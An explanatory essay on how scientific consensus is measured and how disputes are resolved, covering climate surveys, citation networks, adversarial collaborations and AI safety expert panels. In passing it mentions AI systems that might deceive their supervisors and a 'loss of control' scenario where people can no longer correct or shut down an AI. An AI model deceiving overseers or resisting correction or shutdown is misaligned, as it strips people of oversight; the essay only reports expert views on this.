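The first figure is the famous one, and it is the most sensible of the four if scientists who don't mention the cause of warming hold much the same views as those who do. This may well be true, because authors seldom use an abstract to state what their readers already accept. A biologist who studies finches won't usually mention that species evolve. Cook's team checked this by asking authors to rate their own papers. In these ratings, the share of papers with no position fell from about two thirds to just over a third, and 97.2% of the papers that took a position endorsed human-caused warming. Only about one in seven of the authors they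 emailed replied, but the result makes it unlikely that many authors whose abstracts took no position disagreed.

A comment republished by Ikon London Magazine claims that the true figure is 0.3%. To get this figure, critics counted only abstracts that clearly blamed people for more than half of the warming. They accepted 41 of the 64 that Cook's volunteers had put in that category, and divided by all 11,944. But only nine abstracts said that people had caused less than half, so by the same method fewer than 0.1% of papers reject the consensus. Both figures are low mostly because authors rarely put a number on the human contribution in an abstract. The critics do have a point about the wording, since about three quarters of the endorsements were only implied, for instance by a paper on how to cut emissions. The 97% is therefore good evidence that scientists think people are warming the climate,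 but weaker evidence that they think people have caused most of the warming.

The economist Richard Tol made more careful criticisms. In *Comment on ‘Quantifying the consensus on anthropogenic global warming’* (2016), he objected that Cook's team had not tested whether some volunteers rated differently from others, had left many abstracts unaccounted for, and had not explained how they kept the ratings independent. In an earlier paper, he had tried to correct for the volunteers' mistakes and arrived at 91%. For the figure to be that low, about 270 more abstracts would have to reject or doubt human-caused warming, over three times as many as the volunteers found rejecting it. Cook and his colleagues replied that these papers didn't exist. They also pointed out that Tol had compared their result with surveys of people who weren't climate specialists, such as economic geologists, who look for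 minerals and fuels.

Tol was right that the team should have reported more about its methods, but his correction is hard to believe without the missing papers. He didn't think the mistakes had hidden a real dispute, and wrote that he had very little reason to doubt the consensus was correct.

Lynas, Houlton and Perry (2021) repeated the exercise with 3,000 papers chosen at random from 88,125 published since 2012. After excluding 282 irrelevant papers, they found that four of the rest were sceptical, so 99.85% were not. Among the 849 papers that took a position, 99.5% endorsed human-caused warming. They also searched all 88,125 papers for words that sceptics tend to use, and found 28 sceptical papers.

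The psychologist José Duarte (2026) complains in *Die Forschung zum Klimakonsens ist die schlechteste und unhaltbarste Forschung* that many irrelevant papers remained. He gives the example of a paper about solvents for revealing fingerprints, which was included because its abstract mentioned global warming. This is a fair criticism, since an expert on fingerprints has no special knowledge of the climate, but it hardly affects the result. If half of the endorsing papers were irrelevant and all four sceptical ones were relevant, the figure would still be 99%.

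Mike Hulme, the geographer who compared assessment panels with parliaments, objected to the 97% study on different grounds. In a comment quoted in Net Zero Scandal's *The consensus without an object* (2013), he called it "poorly conceived, poorly designed and poorly executed" and said that it obscured the complexities of the climate issue. The study was better designed than he claimed, but it measured agreement on one of the least disputed questions in climate science. Politicians then cited it in arguments over how to respond to climate change, a question on which scientists agree much less.

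### Asking scientists

A survey can ask about the exact claim in dispute, even if no abstract states it. In 2008 Peter Doran and his student Maggie Kendall Zimmerman asked 10,257 Earth scientists whether human activity was a significant factor in changing global temperatures, and about 31% replied. The answers, published in 2009, depended heavily on the kind of scientist.

| Group | Answered yes |
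|---|---|
| Economic geologists | 47% |
| Meteorologists | 64% |
| Everyone who replied | 82% |
| Climate specialists who published mostly on climate change | 97% |

The last figure became another famous 97%, but it comes from the answers of 77 people, 75 of whom said yes. With so few people, the true share among similar specialists could easily be anywhere from 91% to 99%. The question was also weak, since someone could call human activity "significant" and still think most of the warming was natural.

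In 2021, Krista Myers, Doran and three colleagues published a larger survey with a stricter question. Of about 2,800 Earth scientists who replied, 91% said that the Earth was warming mostly because of human activity. Among the 153 whose climate expertise the researchers had checked, 98.7% said so. The earlier result was therefore about right, despite its small sample.

Specialists know the evidence best, but their views are hard to weigh because people choose a specialism partly based on what they already believe. In the 2009 survey of philosophers, about 15% of all respondents accepted or leaned towards the existence of God, compared with 72% of those who specialised in the philosophy of religion. The specialists may know better arguments, but the gap is probably because believers are drawn to the subject. Surveys of AI researchers have the same difficulty, since people who worry about AI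 are more likely to become safety researchers.

A good survey should therefore report results for several groups separately. If neighbouring fields agree less than the specialists do, as in climate science, researchers can check whether agreement rises with knowledge of the evidence or only with commitment to the subject. Agreement among specialists is more likely to reflect knowledge of the evidence in climate science than in the philosophy of religion, because geologists who doubt the conclusions of climate research have little reason to avoid the field, and its specialists can point to evidence that outsiders can examine.

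### The origin of COVID-19

In February 2020, 27 scientists wrote in *The Lancet* that researchers in several countries "overwhelmingly" concluded that the virus behind COVID-19 came from wildlife. They condemned suggestions to the contrary as conspiracy theories. The letter did not mention that its main organiser led a charity that had funded coronavirus research in Wuhan, where the pandemic began. Mills (2021) argued in *Manufacturing Consensus* that there had never been a scientific consensus on the virus's origin.

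Ackerman, Behlendorf and colleagues published the first good data on the question in *The Origin and Implications of the COVID-19 Pandemic* (2024), an expert survey for the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute, an American think tank. They invited 1,138 people, mostly virologists and epidemiologists, and got usable answers from 168 in 47 countries. They kept the answers anonymous and left out countries without political freedom, including China, so that nobody had to fear punishment for answering.

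On average, the experts thought there was a 77% chance that the virus had spread naturally from animals and a 21% chance of a research-related accident. The median estimate for a natural origin was 90%, and a quarter of the experts put it above 95%. But one in five thought another origin was at least as likely as a natural one. Only 12% thought no further research was needed.

Both sides had therefore overstated their case. Most experts favoured a natural origin, but a fifth were unconvinced, which is too many for a consensus that rules out the alternative. The survey took place about four years after the letter, so it can't show what experts thought in 2020. Only 15% of those invited completed it, which may be one reason why, according to Medical Brief, some people praised it as important and others dismissed it as fake. Still, asking for probabilities was a good idea, because a yes-or-no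 question would have shown that 80% favoured a natural origin but not how many of them had real doubts.

Physicists also seem to agree less than outsiders suppose. Brothers Judd Blog's *A Choice of Ideologies* (2026) quotes a Gizmodo report on a large survey run by the American Physical Society and the Perimeter Institute. Barely half of respondents supported inflation, the idea that the universe expanded extremely fast in its first instant, though popular accounts often present it as standard. This may reflect Miller's distinction between acceptance and belief. A cosmologist can build on inflation in her papers while thinking it only as likely as not to be true, so a count of papers would show far more agreement than a survey.

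### Ten-second surveys

Most surveys of scientists take months and get few replies. Peter Vickers, a philosopher at Durham University, is trying to make them fast and repeatable. In his first attempt, according to Coda Story, he asked colleagues whether grass is green, expecting them to agree, but the question started an argument about whether objects really have colours.

In June 2023, Vickers, Adamo and colleagues asked scientists in 12 countries about a more careful statement, that science has put it "beyond reasonable doubt" that a virus causes COVID-19. Each scientist got a very short email, usually from someone at their own university, and could answer in about ten seconds. *Development of a novel methodology for ascertaining scientific opinion* reports that 6,807 of the 20,085 scientists contacted replied, or 34%, a much higher rate than in the COVID-19 origin survey. Of those who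 replied, 93.2% agreed with the statement.

That seems low for a claim that hardly any scientist disputes. In Argentina only 78% agreed. The researchers suspected that "beyond reasonable doubt" sounded odd in Spanish, or that scientists who had studied philosophy were reluctant to call anything certain, especially since the email came from a philosopher. They then asked the Argentine scientists whether scientific evidence "shows us" that a virus causes COVID-19. Of the 143 who replied, 142 agreed and one was neutral. Agreement was more than 20 percentage points higher with the new wording, though some of the difference may be because fewer people replied the second time.

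People who replied late also agreed less. Agreement was 95.2% among the first 4,505 to reply, which means it was about 89% among those who replied later. If those who never replied were like the late group, agreement among everyone surveyed would be about 91%. That difference doesn't change the conclusion here, but on a more divided question it could change which view has the majority.

Vickers and his colleagues recommend treating 93% as a baseline. If a later survey uses the same method and also gets about 93%, scientists probably agree on the claim it tested about as strongly as they agree on the cause of COVID-19. This is more sensible than setting a threshold such as 95%, because researchers can reasonably score the same votes in several ways. For example, they could leave out people who chose "neutral" or give more weight to those who agreed strongly.

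The network, now called C-SCOPE, has provisional agreement from more than 80 institutions. Its most interesting results so far come from a 2024 survey about life on other planets, described in Durham University's *Do aliens exist*. About 87% of the astrobiologists surveyed, who study the possibility of such life, thought that at least simple life probably exists somewhere else. Other scientists gave much the same answer, so enthusiasm for the subject can't explain the result. But nobody has found any such life, so the agreement rests on very little direct evidence.

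In April 2025 astronomers announced that the atmosphere of a distant planet, K2-18b, might contain traces of a gas that living things produce on Earth. News reports treated the announcement as a breakthrough. Vickers's team sent out a survey eight days later. *Does a distant alien world harbor promising signs of life* (2026) reports that only 6.6% of the 496 astrobiologists who replied thought that scientists had probably found life there. Durham University's *Could it be aliens* (2026) describes a second survey that September, after NASA announced that spots on a Martian rock might be a sign of ancient microbes. Astrobiologists found this evidence more persuasive, but about 40% chose "neutral", compared with 28% in the first survey.

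A journalist who wanted experts' views on K2-18b would normally have phoned three or four of them. A survey this fast gives a much better answer while the story is still in the news. It also records what scientists believed before later evidence arrived, so someone can check how often their first impressions were right.

### Mapping citations

A third method uses the citations between papers, so it needs no ratings of abstracts or replies from scientists. The sociologists Uri Shwed and Peter Bearman developed it in *The temporal structure of scientific consensus formation* (2010) from Latour's idea that accepted claims become black boxes, which scientists use without re-examining. While scientists still dispute a claim, the papers about it should form separate clusters, with most citations going to papers in the same cluster. Once they accept it, the clusters should become less distinct,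 because everyone cites the same work.

To measure this, Shwed and Bearman collected the papers on a question and let a computer divide them into groups. The computer looked for the division with the highest "modularity", which is the share of citations that stay inside a group minus the share that would do so by chance:

Q = Σ [Lᵢ / m − (dᵢ / 2m)²]

Here m is the total number of citations, Lᵢ is the number inside group i, and dᵢ is the number of times papers in that group give or receive a citation. Suppose two equally active groups make 100 citations in total, 90 of them to papers in the same group. We would expect 50 by chance, so Q is 0.9 − 0.5 = 0.4. If only 60 were to papers in the same group, Q would be 0.1. Q tends to be higher for larger literatures, so Shwed and Bearman adjusted it for size and tracked it over time.

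According to a summary on Grantome, a database of research grants, the researchers tested the method on six questions that scientists regard as settled, including whether smoking causes cancer, which it does, and whether coffee does, which it doesn't. The divisions became less important as consensus formed. The researchers then applied the method to two questions that people still argued about: whether mobile phones cause cancer and whether the measles, mumps and rubella vaccine causes autism.

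Shwed and Bearman found that a literature can develop in three ways, which they summarise in *Symmetry Is Beautiful* (2012). In a spiral, scientists answer one question and quickly move on to new ones, as in climate research. In a cycle, they keep returning to the same question, as they did with smoking in the 1950s. In a flat pattern, they were never much divided but keep publishing because of criticism from outside, as happened with research on autism and vaccines. A newspaper reader who saw many studies on vaccines might have assumed that scientists were split, but scientists did most of those studies in response to frightened parents and campaigners.

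Jeroen Bruggeman, Vincent Traag and Justus Uitermark objected that the method ignores whether a citation is friendly or hostile. If two camps constantly cite each other to attack, the computer may put them in the same group and make a fierce dispute look like a consensus. They proposed marking each citation as positive or negative. Shwed and Bearman replied that their critics had misunderstood what the groups were for. The method, they said, measures how much a literature's divisions matter as a whole, and being in the same group doesn't have to mean being allies. They also pointed out that marking the citations would require expert judgement, and the method was meant to avoid relying on experts who might be biased.

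In their second reply they explain why they made this choice, but the problem remains. Hostile citations seem to be rare. In 2015 Christian Catalini and two colleagues found that only about 2% of citations in a leading immunology journal were critical. But hostile citations are probably more common in the disputes this method is supposed to detect.

The dispute over dietary salt, one of the most bitter in public health, suggests that citations alone can make a dispute look nearly settled when it is not. Reports on salt were only slightly more likely to cite a given report from their own side (about 21%) than one from the other side (about 15%). If the two camps were equal in size, about 58% of citations would stay within a camp, and the modularity Q for that division would be only 0.08.

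The score can also be high for reasons that have nothing to do with disagreement. *Mapping Interdisciplinary Fields* followed a similar network of HIV research from 1988 to 2008, in which papers were linked if they cited the same sources. Scientists learned much more about the disease over those twenty years, but the divisions in the network grew, probably because researchers had specialised. The score dropped sharply after the two journals in the study began to label papers by discipline. The method therefore works best for noticing that a field has changed, and someone still has to read the papers to find out why.

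### Reasons, independence and silent doubt

In 1975, all three methods would probably have found strong agreement that excess acid caused ulcers. Few papers defended the bacterial theory, most specialists would have rejected it in a survey, and there was no rival cluster of citations. These measurements of agreement would have been accurate even though the doctors were wrong about the cause.

A percentage doesn't show why people agree. Two alignment researchers might both say that today's training methods will fail on more capable systems, one because she expects the systems to deceive their supervisors and the other because he expects the supervisors to miss unintentional mistakes. A survey would count them as agreeing, but they would want different experiments. Ackerman and colleagues went further than most by asking experts what they would conclude if somebody proved where COVID-19 came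 from. If the cause was shown to be a research accident, 42% said they would think another such accident more likely to cause the next pandemic. Answers like these are more useful than a simple vote because they show which evidence people think matters.

It is also hard to tell how many of the scientists who agree reached their view independently. Cook's 3,896 endorsements are not all independent evidence, because many authors wrote several of the papers and relied on the same temperature records. The economist Paul David's *Cooperation, Creativity and Closure* models scientists who exchange opinions and shows that their eventual agreement can depend on accidents of who influenced whom early on. Citation maps could in principle reveal this dependence, but Shwed and Bearman's method would count a field in which everyone relied on one bad study as having reached consensus.

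Private doubts are the hardest to measure. Papers and citations can't record them, and an anonymous survey records them only if the doubters reply. A count of papers would have missed much of physicists' scepticism about Weber's gravitational waves before Garwin spoke out. Vickers and his colleagues suggest asking scientists both what they believe and what they think their colleagues believe. If most people in a field doubt a claim but assume that the others accept it, publishing both sets of answers might be enough to end the consensus.

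## What procedures have been designed to resolve scientific disagreement?

Besides measuring disagreements, scientists since the 1950s have designed procedures to settle them, or at least to stop the two sides from talking past each other. Each procedure addresses a particular problem, such as advisers who have already made up their minds or researchers who explain away results they dislike.

### The science court

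In the 1970s, American politicians who wanted to know whether nuclear power was safe could find eminent scientists on both sides. In *The Science Court* (1993), the sociologist Allan Mazur recalls that one newspaper advertisement listed hundreds of scientists who opposed nuclear power and another listed hundreds who supported it.

In 1967, the physicist Arthur Kantrowitz proposed an institution for resolving scientific disputes, which journalists called a "science court". He distrusted advisory committees because their members often had fixed opinions and answered to nobody. According to *Science Court* (Jurs, 2010), he wanted the institution to separate questions of fact from questions of policy, keep the people who judged a claim apart from those who argued for it, and publish its conclusions. For example, the court could rule on how many cancers a given dose of radiation would cause, but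 not on how many cancers were acceptable in exchange for electricity.

A task force under President Gerald Ford worked out the details in 1976. Scientists on each side would present their case and cross-examine their opponents in front of expert judges. Kantrowitz thought the judges should come from neighbouring fields, so that they could follow the argument but would not have already taken a side. The judges would list the claims both sides accepted, rule on the disputed ones where they could, and say which ones nobody could yet settle.

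About 250 people discussed the plan at a meeting in Virginia that September. The anthropologist Margaret Mead, its most famous critic, ended up endorsing a trial run. By January 1977 the leaders of the main scientific societies had endorsed one too, but that month Jimmy Carter replaced Ford, and the new administration had other priorities. The governor of Minnesota then suggested a science court for a dispute over a high-voltage power line, but a mediator couldn't get the two sides to agree to it, and no official science court ever sat.

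Some critics compared the idea to the trial of Galileo. A better objection was that somebody has to choose which facts the court will judge, and that choice is political. The political theorist Zeynep Pamuk likewise argues that people can't debate the science separately from the use they want to make of it (*Zeynep Pamuk on the Case for Creating Science Courts*, Undark, 2022). Mazur calls this a red herring. He and Kantrowitz ran several small trials at universities and never had serious trouble separating the facts from the policy. The trials are good evidence that people can discuss a factual question on its own once somebody has chosen it, but they don't show who should choose. In Minnesota, a ruling on health effects would have done little for farmers who objected to having the line on their land at all.

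One of Mazur's trials was also about power lines. He asked two scientists who thought the lines were dangerous to list their factual claims, and sent the list to their opponents, who called it vague and untestable. The two scientists rewrote it, and their opponents thought the new version was much better. The two sides had argued for three years and testified at the same hearings, but had never discussed their disagreements directly.

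Mazur concluded from trials like this that opposing experts disagree about less than they think, and that nobody usually has the data to answer the questions they still disagree about. He decided that a science court didn't need judges, because they would mostly have to rule that nobody knew. Ruling out judges altogether probably goes too far. By 1995, for instance, judges could have ruled against Duesberg's claim that HIV was harmless. But Mazur's simpler version, in which a referee helps each side write down what it accepts and disputes, seems to provide much of the benefit.

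Mazur also noticed that the side losing the political fight always wanted a hearing, while the winning side had to be pushed into one. Kantrowitz claimed that the mere threat of a science court had once helped to change the official advice on routine breast X-rays for women under 50. If so, the settlement didn't last, because the dispute that engulfed an NIH panel in 1997 was about mammograms for women in their forties.

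### Adversarial collaboration

The psychologist Daniel Kahneman disliked the usual exchange of hostile articles, which he called "angry science". In 2001 he, Ralph Hertwig and Barbara Mellers published a joint study of a question on which he and Hertwig disagreed, with Mellers as the neutral arbiter. They also proposed rules for anyone who wanted to do the same:

- Both sides design the first study together. Each says in advance which results would change its mind, at least to some extent.
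- The arbiter records these predictions and controls the data.
- Everyone accepts that the first study will be inconclusive, and each side may propose another.
- They publish the results together. If they still disagree, each side writes its own discussion, at a length fixed beforehand. If one side refuses to cooperate, the arbiter can publish without it.

Kahneman and Hertwig disagreed about a common error in judging probabilities. After reading about Linda, an outspoken former philosophy student, many people think she is more likely to be a feminist bank teller than a bank teller, which is impossible because every feminist bank teller is a bank teller. Hertwig expected the error to mostly disappear if people were asked how many women out of 100 fit each description, and Kahneman didn't. The experiments gave each of them some support, and they interpreted the results differently.

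### Two theories of consciousness

Researchers have since applied the idea on a much larger scale in the Cogitate project, which tested two theories of consciousness. Integrated information theory, developed by Giulio Tononi, identifies consciousness with a network's ability to influence itself. Its supporters expect the relevant network to be mainly at the back of the brain. Global neuronal workspace theory, whose best-known advocate is Stanislas Dehaene, holds that people become conscious of something when information about it is broadcast widely across the brain, and that the prefrontal cortex, at the front of the brain, is central to this process.

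Tononi, Dehaene and a group of researchers who favoured neither integrated information theory nor global neuronal workspace theory agreed on the predictions, the methods and what would count as a failure. *An adversarial collaboration protocol for testing contrasting predictions of global neuronal workspace* (Melloni, Mudrik and colleagues, 2023) set out the plan, and *Adversarial testing of global neuronal workspace and integrated information theories of consciousness* (Ferrante, Gorska-Klimowska and colleagues, 2025) reported the results. The results appeared in *Nature* after seven years of work, according to the project's website, ARC-COGITATE.

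The researchers showed 256 people pictures of faces, objects, letters and meaningless symbols, each for 0.5 to 1.5 seconds. They scanned 120 people with functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI), which locates brain activity precisely but is slow. They scanned another 102 with magnetoencephalography (MEG), which is fast but locates activity less precisely. The other 34 were epilepsy patients who already had electrodes in their brains. These electrodes are both fast and precise but cover only some areas. The neutral researchers collected and analysed all the data. For fMRI and MEG, they refined the analysis on a third of the data and then ran it on the rest.

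| Question | Integrated information theory | Global neuronal workspace theory |
|---|---|---|
| Where does the brain hold information about what a person sees? | Mostly at the back, so adding data from the front shouldn't help. This was correct. | In the prefrontal cortex as well. This was correct for the type of picture, but mostly not for which way a face was turned. |
| What happens while a picture stays on the screen? | Activity at the back lasts as long as the picture. This was correct, but at only a few electrodes. | The prefrontal cortex responds when the picture appears and again when it vanishes. It responded only when the picture appeared. |
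| Which areas synchronise? | Areas at the back stay synchronised for as long as the person sees the picture. They did not. | The prefrontal cortex briefly synchronises with areas that respond to faces or objects. The planned measure found no sign of this. |

The lack of lasting synchronisation was the worst result for integrated information theory, because the theory holds that connections within the network determine what a person experiences. However, a weakness of the test was that only 12 electrodes were in the early visual areas that mattered most for this prediction, compared with 472 in the prefrontal cortex. Information about which way a face was turned also faded after half a second, even though people could still see the face.

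The worst result for the workspace theory was the missing response when the picture vanished. None of the 655 electrodes in the prefrontal cortex showed the predicted pattern, but ten electrodes elsewhere did, so the method could detect it. The theory did better on synchronisation when the researchers tried a measure outside their original plan. They found brief links between the prefrontal cortex and the areas that respond to faces and objects, at about the time the theory predicted. This is worth following up, but it is weaker evidence than the same result from a planned test.

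Neither side treated the results as a refutation. Tononi's side accepted that its third prediction had failed, but said the other results supported its main claim, that the back of the brain is sufficient for consciousness. *Beyond Cortical Signatures* notes that supporters of the workspace theory published their own interpretation of the data. They could argue that people had little reason to notice when a picture vanished. Ferrante and colleagues think the disappearance clearly changed what people experienced, so the workspace should have registered it. They gave no overall verdict and invited readers to weigh the evidence themselves.

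No leading supporter of either theory has publicly switched sides. Christof Koch, who supports integrated information theory, lost a bet to the philosopher David Chalmers in 2023, but the bet wasn't about the theory. Koch had bet in 1998 that scientists would find the seat of consciousness in the brain within 25 years. The first results did little to calm the argument. A few months after the team announced them, more than 100 researchers signed a letter that called integrated information theory pseudoscience.

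The supporters could keep their theories because the experiment tested where in the brain consciousness might arise, not the core idea of either theory. Ferrante and colleagues admit that a theorist could change the location and keep the rest. This is Duhem's problem, and agreeing on the predictions beforehand reduces it but doesn't remove it. Nautilus' *Inside the Big Bet on Consciousness* (2025) cites Kahneman's view that these projects can be worthwhile because onlookers may change their minds even if the adversaries don't. Some evidence from psychology supports this. In 2021 Alex McDiarmid and colleagues reported that psychologists changed their beliefs about well-known findings after large attempts to repeat them, though by less than the evidence justified.

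Both sides are still taking part in new tests. *Protocol for testing global neuronal workspace and integrated information theories of consciousness* (Gibbons, McBride and colleagues, 2026) describes a planned test in mice and non-human primates. Tononi, Koch and the workspace theorist Lionel Naccache are among its co-authors. The original team has also registered plans for a second experiment in people. Another project, INTREPID, is testing integrated information theory against two other rivals.

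### When adversaries do agree

Some adversaries have changed their minds. In the 1980s the psychologists Gary Latham and Miriam Erez disagreed about whether people work harder towards goals they have helped set, and each had experiments that supported their view. With their colleague Edwin Locke as mediator, they compared methods and ran new experiments together. They found that Erez had given people their goals curtly, while Latham had explained the reasons for them. This accounted for most of the difference between their results, and they published the explanation together in 1988.

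Kahneman had a similar success near the end of his life. In 2010 he and the economist Angus Deaton had reported that Americans' day-to-day happiness stopped rising once income passed about $75,000 a year. In 2021 Matthew Killingsworth found that it kept rising. He and Kahneman re-examined his data, again with Mellers as arbiter, and in 2023 reported that happiness levelled off only among roughly the unhappiest fifth of people. The older survey had detected misery better than it distinguished degrees of happiness, so Kahneman and Deaton had found a real pattern but applied it to everyone.

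In these cases, the researchers only had to explain why two sets of results differed, and the explanation showed that neither side had been foolish. Tononi and Dehaene, by contrast, would have had to give up theories they had spent decades developing. So adversarial collaboration seems most likely to change the participants' minds when the dispute is narrow and both sides can look for a hidden difference in methods.

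### Committing before the results

Researchers can often analyse the same data in several ways, and may honestly convince themselves that the analysis with the most exciting result is the best. Journals make this worse by preferring positive findings. In 2013 the journal *Cortex* introduced registered reports to address both problems. Reviewers assess the question and methods before the researchers collect any data, and the journal promises to publish the study whatever the result. This can also help when researchers disagree, because a hostile reviewer has to object to the method before knowing which side the result will support.

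In 2021, Anne Scheel and colleagues compared 71 registered reports in psychology with 152 ordinary papers. Of the ordinary papers, 96% confirmed their first hypothesis, but only 44% of the registered reports did. Some of this gap could exist because researchers choose registered reports when they doubt a claim, and 41 of the reports were attempts to repeat earlier studies. But only half of the other 30 confirmed their hypothesis. The 96% is too high to believe anyway, since psychologists would have to guess right almost every time.

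Robert Kaplan and Veronica Irvin examined large heart-disease trials funded by the US government. Before 2000, 17 of 30 found a significant benefit. After 2000, when researchers had to register their main outcome in advance, only 2 of 25 did. Better standard care may also have made it harder for new treatments to show a benefit, so registration probably doesn't explain the whole drop.

Physicists also use blind analysis, in which they hide the answer from themselves until they have finished looking for errors. This prevents the mistake Einstein and de Haas made when they stopped looking as soon as their result matched their theory. In the 1930s the American physicist Frank Dunnington needed to know an angle in his apparatus to calculate the ratio of an electron's charge to its mass. He asked his machinist to make it about 340 degrees but not to tell him the exact figure, and he measured it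 only after finishing everything else. The secret clock setting in Fermilab's muon experiment served the same purpose. The method takes few resources and works well against wishful thinking, but it can't reveal an error that nobody thinks to look for.

LIGO's physicists tested themselves with a fake discovery. A few of them were allowed to secretly shake the detectors' mirrors to imitate a gravitational wave. Everyone else knew this might happen, but not when. On 16 September 2010 a strong signal appeared, apparently from the direction of the constellation Canis Major, so people called it the "Big Dog". Hundreds of physicists spent six months checking it. They calculated that noise would produce such a signal less than once in 7,000 years, and wrote a paper to announce the discovery. In March 2011 they met in California to open a sealed envelope, and learned that the signal was fake.

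The exercise tested the whole group on a case with a known right answer, a test that Weber's critics had lacked. It also showed that the group could be too cautious as well as too credulous, since they had noticed an earlier fake in 2007 but thought the evidence was too weak to claim a discovery. But the organisers gave their fake the shape that general relativity predicts, so finding it showed that the analysts could detect the waves they expected and was weaker evidence that they could detect other kinds. Safety researchers who plant a known fault in an AI system to test their methods face the same limitation.

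### Pooling judgement

Sometimes nobody can run an experiment in time, and the best evidence is expert opinion. If the experts meet to discuss the question, the most senior or talkative person may dominate. Norman Dalkey and Olaf Helmer developed the Delphi method at the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, to avoid this. Experts answer questions separately, then see one another's answers and reasons without names, and may revise their own over several rounds.

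In an early study of the Delphi method, seven experts estimated how many atomic bombs the Soviet Union would need to cut American weapons production by a given amount. Their first answers ranged from 50 to 5,000, and their final answers, after some corrections by the organisers, ranged from 167 to 360. Nobody ever found out whether the final estimates were more accurate. In 1999 Gene Rowe and George Wright reviewed experiments on questions with known answers. Delphi groups were more accurate than a simple average of separate opinions in 12 studies, less accurate in two and about equal in two. They were also more accurate than ordinary discussion groups in five studies, less accurate in one and tied in two.

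The Delphi method usually helps, but participants can also converge because they dislike disagreeing with the group. Organisers encourage this when they show only the average answer, without the reasons that would let participants judge it. Delphi panels now help to write medical guidelines and have assessed risks from AI. Many stop once enough members agree, so they can't use their final level of agreement as evidence that they are right.

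Roger Cooke, an American mathematician who worked in the Netherlands, designed a method in which experts don't have to agree at all. He gives more weight to those who do well on test questions whose answers the organisers know. For each question, an expert gives a middle estimate and a range that she is 90% sure contains the answer. Her calibration score is:

C = 1 − F(2N Σ s ln(s/p))

N is the number of test questions. For a perfectly calibrated expert, 5% of the true answers should fall below her range, 45% in its lower part, 45% in its upper part and 5% above it. These four shares are the values of p, and s is the share that actually fell in each part. F is the chi-squared distribution with three degrees of freedom, which converts the mismatch between s and p into a probability. C is roughly the chance that a perfectly calibrated expert would do at least this badly through bad luck.

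Suppose there are 20 test questions. An expert scores 0.62 if two answers fall below her ranges, two above, and eight in each of the two middle parts. A second expert, with five answers in each of the four parts, scores about 0.0001. The organisers multiply this score by another that rewards narrow ranges, because an expert could otherwise do well by giving very wide ones. The first expert would still usually get thousands of times more weight than the second. One or two people often determine most of the result.

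Experts do surprisingly badly on these tests. In one set of 33 studies, about 70% of the experts scored below 0.05. In 2017 Abigail Colson and Cooke tested whether the weights helped by setting them with most of the test questions and trying them on the rest. Forecasts using these weights did better than equally weighted ones in 26 of the 33 studies, on a measure that combines calibration with precision. They did better because they were more precise, though on average they were slightly less well calibrated.

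In 2019, Jonathan Bamber, Michael Oppenheimer and colleagues used Cooke's method to ask 22 specialists about ice sheets, the subject on which the IPCC's scientists couldn't agree in 2007. The combined estimate was that, with about 5°C of warming, the sea had a 5% chance of rising by more than about 2.4 metres by 2100. Governments could plan with that figure even though the specialists still disagreed. The method's weakness is that an expert who knows how much ice Greenland lost last year may be no better than her colleagues at predicting how much it will lose 80 years from now.

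Prediction markets let scientists bet on whether a study will replicate. A trader might buy a contract that pays $1 if a second team gets the same result, and a price of 70 cents suggests about a 70% chance that it will. Traders can profit from doubts they would never publish, so a market can reveal private scepticism that doesn't show up in citation counts. In 2021, Michael Gordon and colleagues combined four such projects, which covered 103 findings from psychology, economics and other social sciences. About half of the findings replicated, and the markets predicted the outcome correctly 73% of the time. Surveys of the same people were right 71% of the time, so betting added very little accuracy.

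### Which procedures change minds?

The participants in a dispute are the hardest people to persuade. Joint investigation persuaded Latham, Erez and Kahneman, but it needed a narrow question and two sides that trusted each other enough to share methods. Delphi panels change participants' minds more reliably, though it is hard to tell how much of the change is due to good reasons. Cooke's method and prediction markets help other people decide what to believe, without trying to change the experts' minds. They need questions whose answers will arrive soon enough to show who was right.

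Registered reports and blind analysis mostly change minds indirectly, by removing excuses for ignoring a result. They work only if both sides accept the method beforehand and the outcome is uncertain. Mazur's exchange of written claims only clarifies a dispute, but it takes almost no time or money and should probably come first. A team that skips it might spend years on an experiment that tests something neither side considers essential.

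All of these procedures also need people to take part, and the side that is ahead has little reason to. Funders and journals can change this. In 2004 the editors of leading medical journals announced that they would soon stop publishing trials that had not been registered in advance. Between May and October 2005, as the deadline passed, the number of trials in the main American registry rose by 73%.

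## What have the expert bodies on AI safety agreed on so far?

Governments have done the most to bring experts on AI safety together. At a summit in Britain in November 2023, they commissioned a regular review of the evidence, and in August 2025 they agreed to create a scientific panel at the United Nations. Singapore has twice hosted researchers from rival companies and countries to agree on what to study. All three efforts produced reports in 2026. Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist who won the Turing Award in 2018, helped lead all three.

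### The International AI Safety Report

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, 2026) is the closest AI equivalent of an IPCC report. More than 100 experts contributed, and 29 countries, the UN, the European Union and the OECD each nominated someone to an advisory panel. But governments have much less power over the text than over an IPCC summary. Under the rules for the first edition, set out in the UK Government's *International Scientific Report on Advanced AI Safety* (2024), the chair picks the writers and decides the final wording. If the advisers can't agree, he settles the point, and those who still object can have their view printed in a footnote or appendix.

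These rules let Bengio's team work quickly and prevent governments from deleting sentences they dislike. Unlike an IPCC summary, however, the Safety Report does not commit governments to its findings, so a government that dislikes them can point out that its only role was to nominate an adviser.

The rules also require the writers to state where experts agree, and where and why they don't. The 2025 edition did this for loss of control, meaning that people could no longer correct an AI system or shut it down. Some experts thought this implausible, some thought it likely, and others thought it fairly unlikely but serious enough to deserve attention. The edition describes this division fairly but doesn't indicate how many experts held each view.

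### The UN panel

The UN General Assembly appointed the 40 members of its Independent International Scientific Panel on AI in February 2026, as proposed by the Secretary-General. They were chosen from more than 2,600 candidates, according to Digital Watch's *UN General Assembly appoints experts to the Independent International Scientific Panel*. Members serve three-year terms as individuals, not as representatives of their governments. The panel first met in March and published a preliminary report on 1 July, after one three-day meeting in person and more than 60 meetings online.

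Maria Ressa, a Filipino journalist who won the Nobel Peace Prize in 2021, co-chairs the panel with Bengio. She said the panel required a broad scientific consensus before it included a finding, according to The National. In a briefing transcribed by the United Nations, she called the report "the minimum we all agree on" and "the floor of our concern".

In a disclaimer in its preliminary report, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026) describes its members' agreement as "broad, but not unilateral" (presumably meaning "unanimous") and doesn't expect any member to endorse every point. The panel hasn't published what share of its members had to accept a finding, so readers can't tell whether 25 or 40 members supported a given sentence.

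Ressa is probably right that alarming claims had to meet a high standard. But the same rule would remove reassuring claims that worried members dispute. The text is therefore limited to claims that both optimists and pessimists accept, which makes it a poor guide to what a typical member expects. Michael Oppenheimer and his colleagues made a similar complaint about the IPCC's 2007 figures for sea-level rise.

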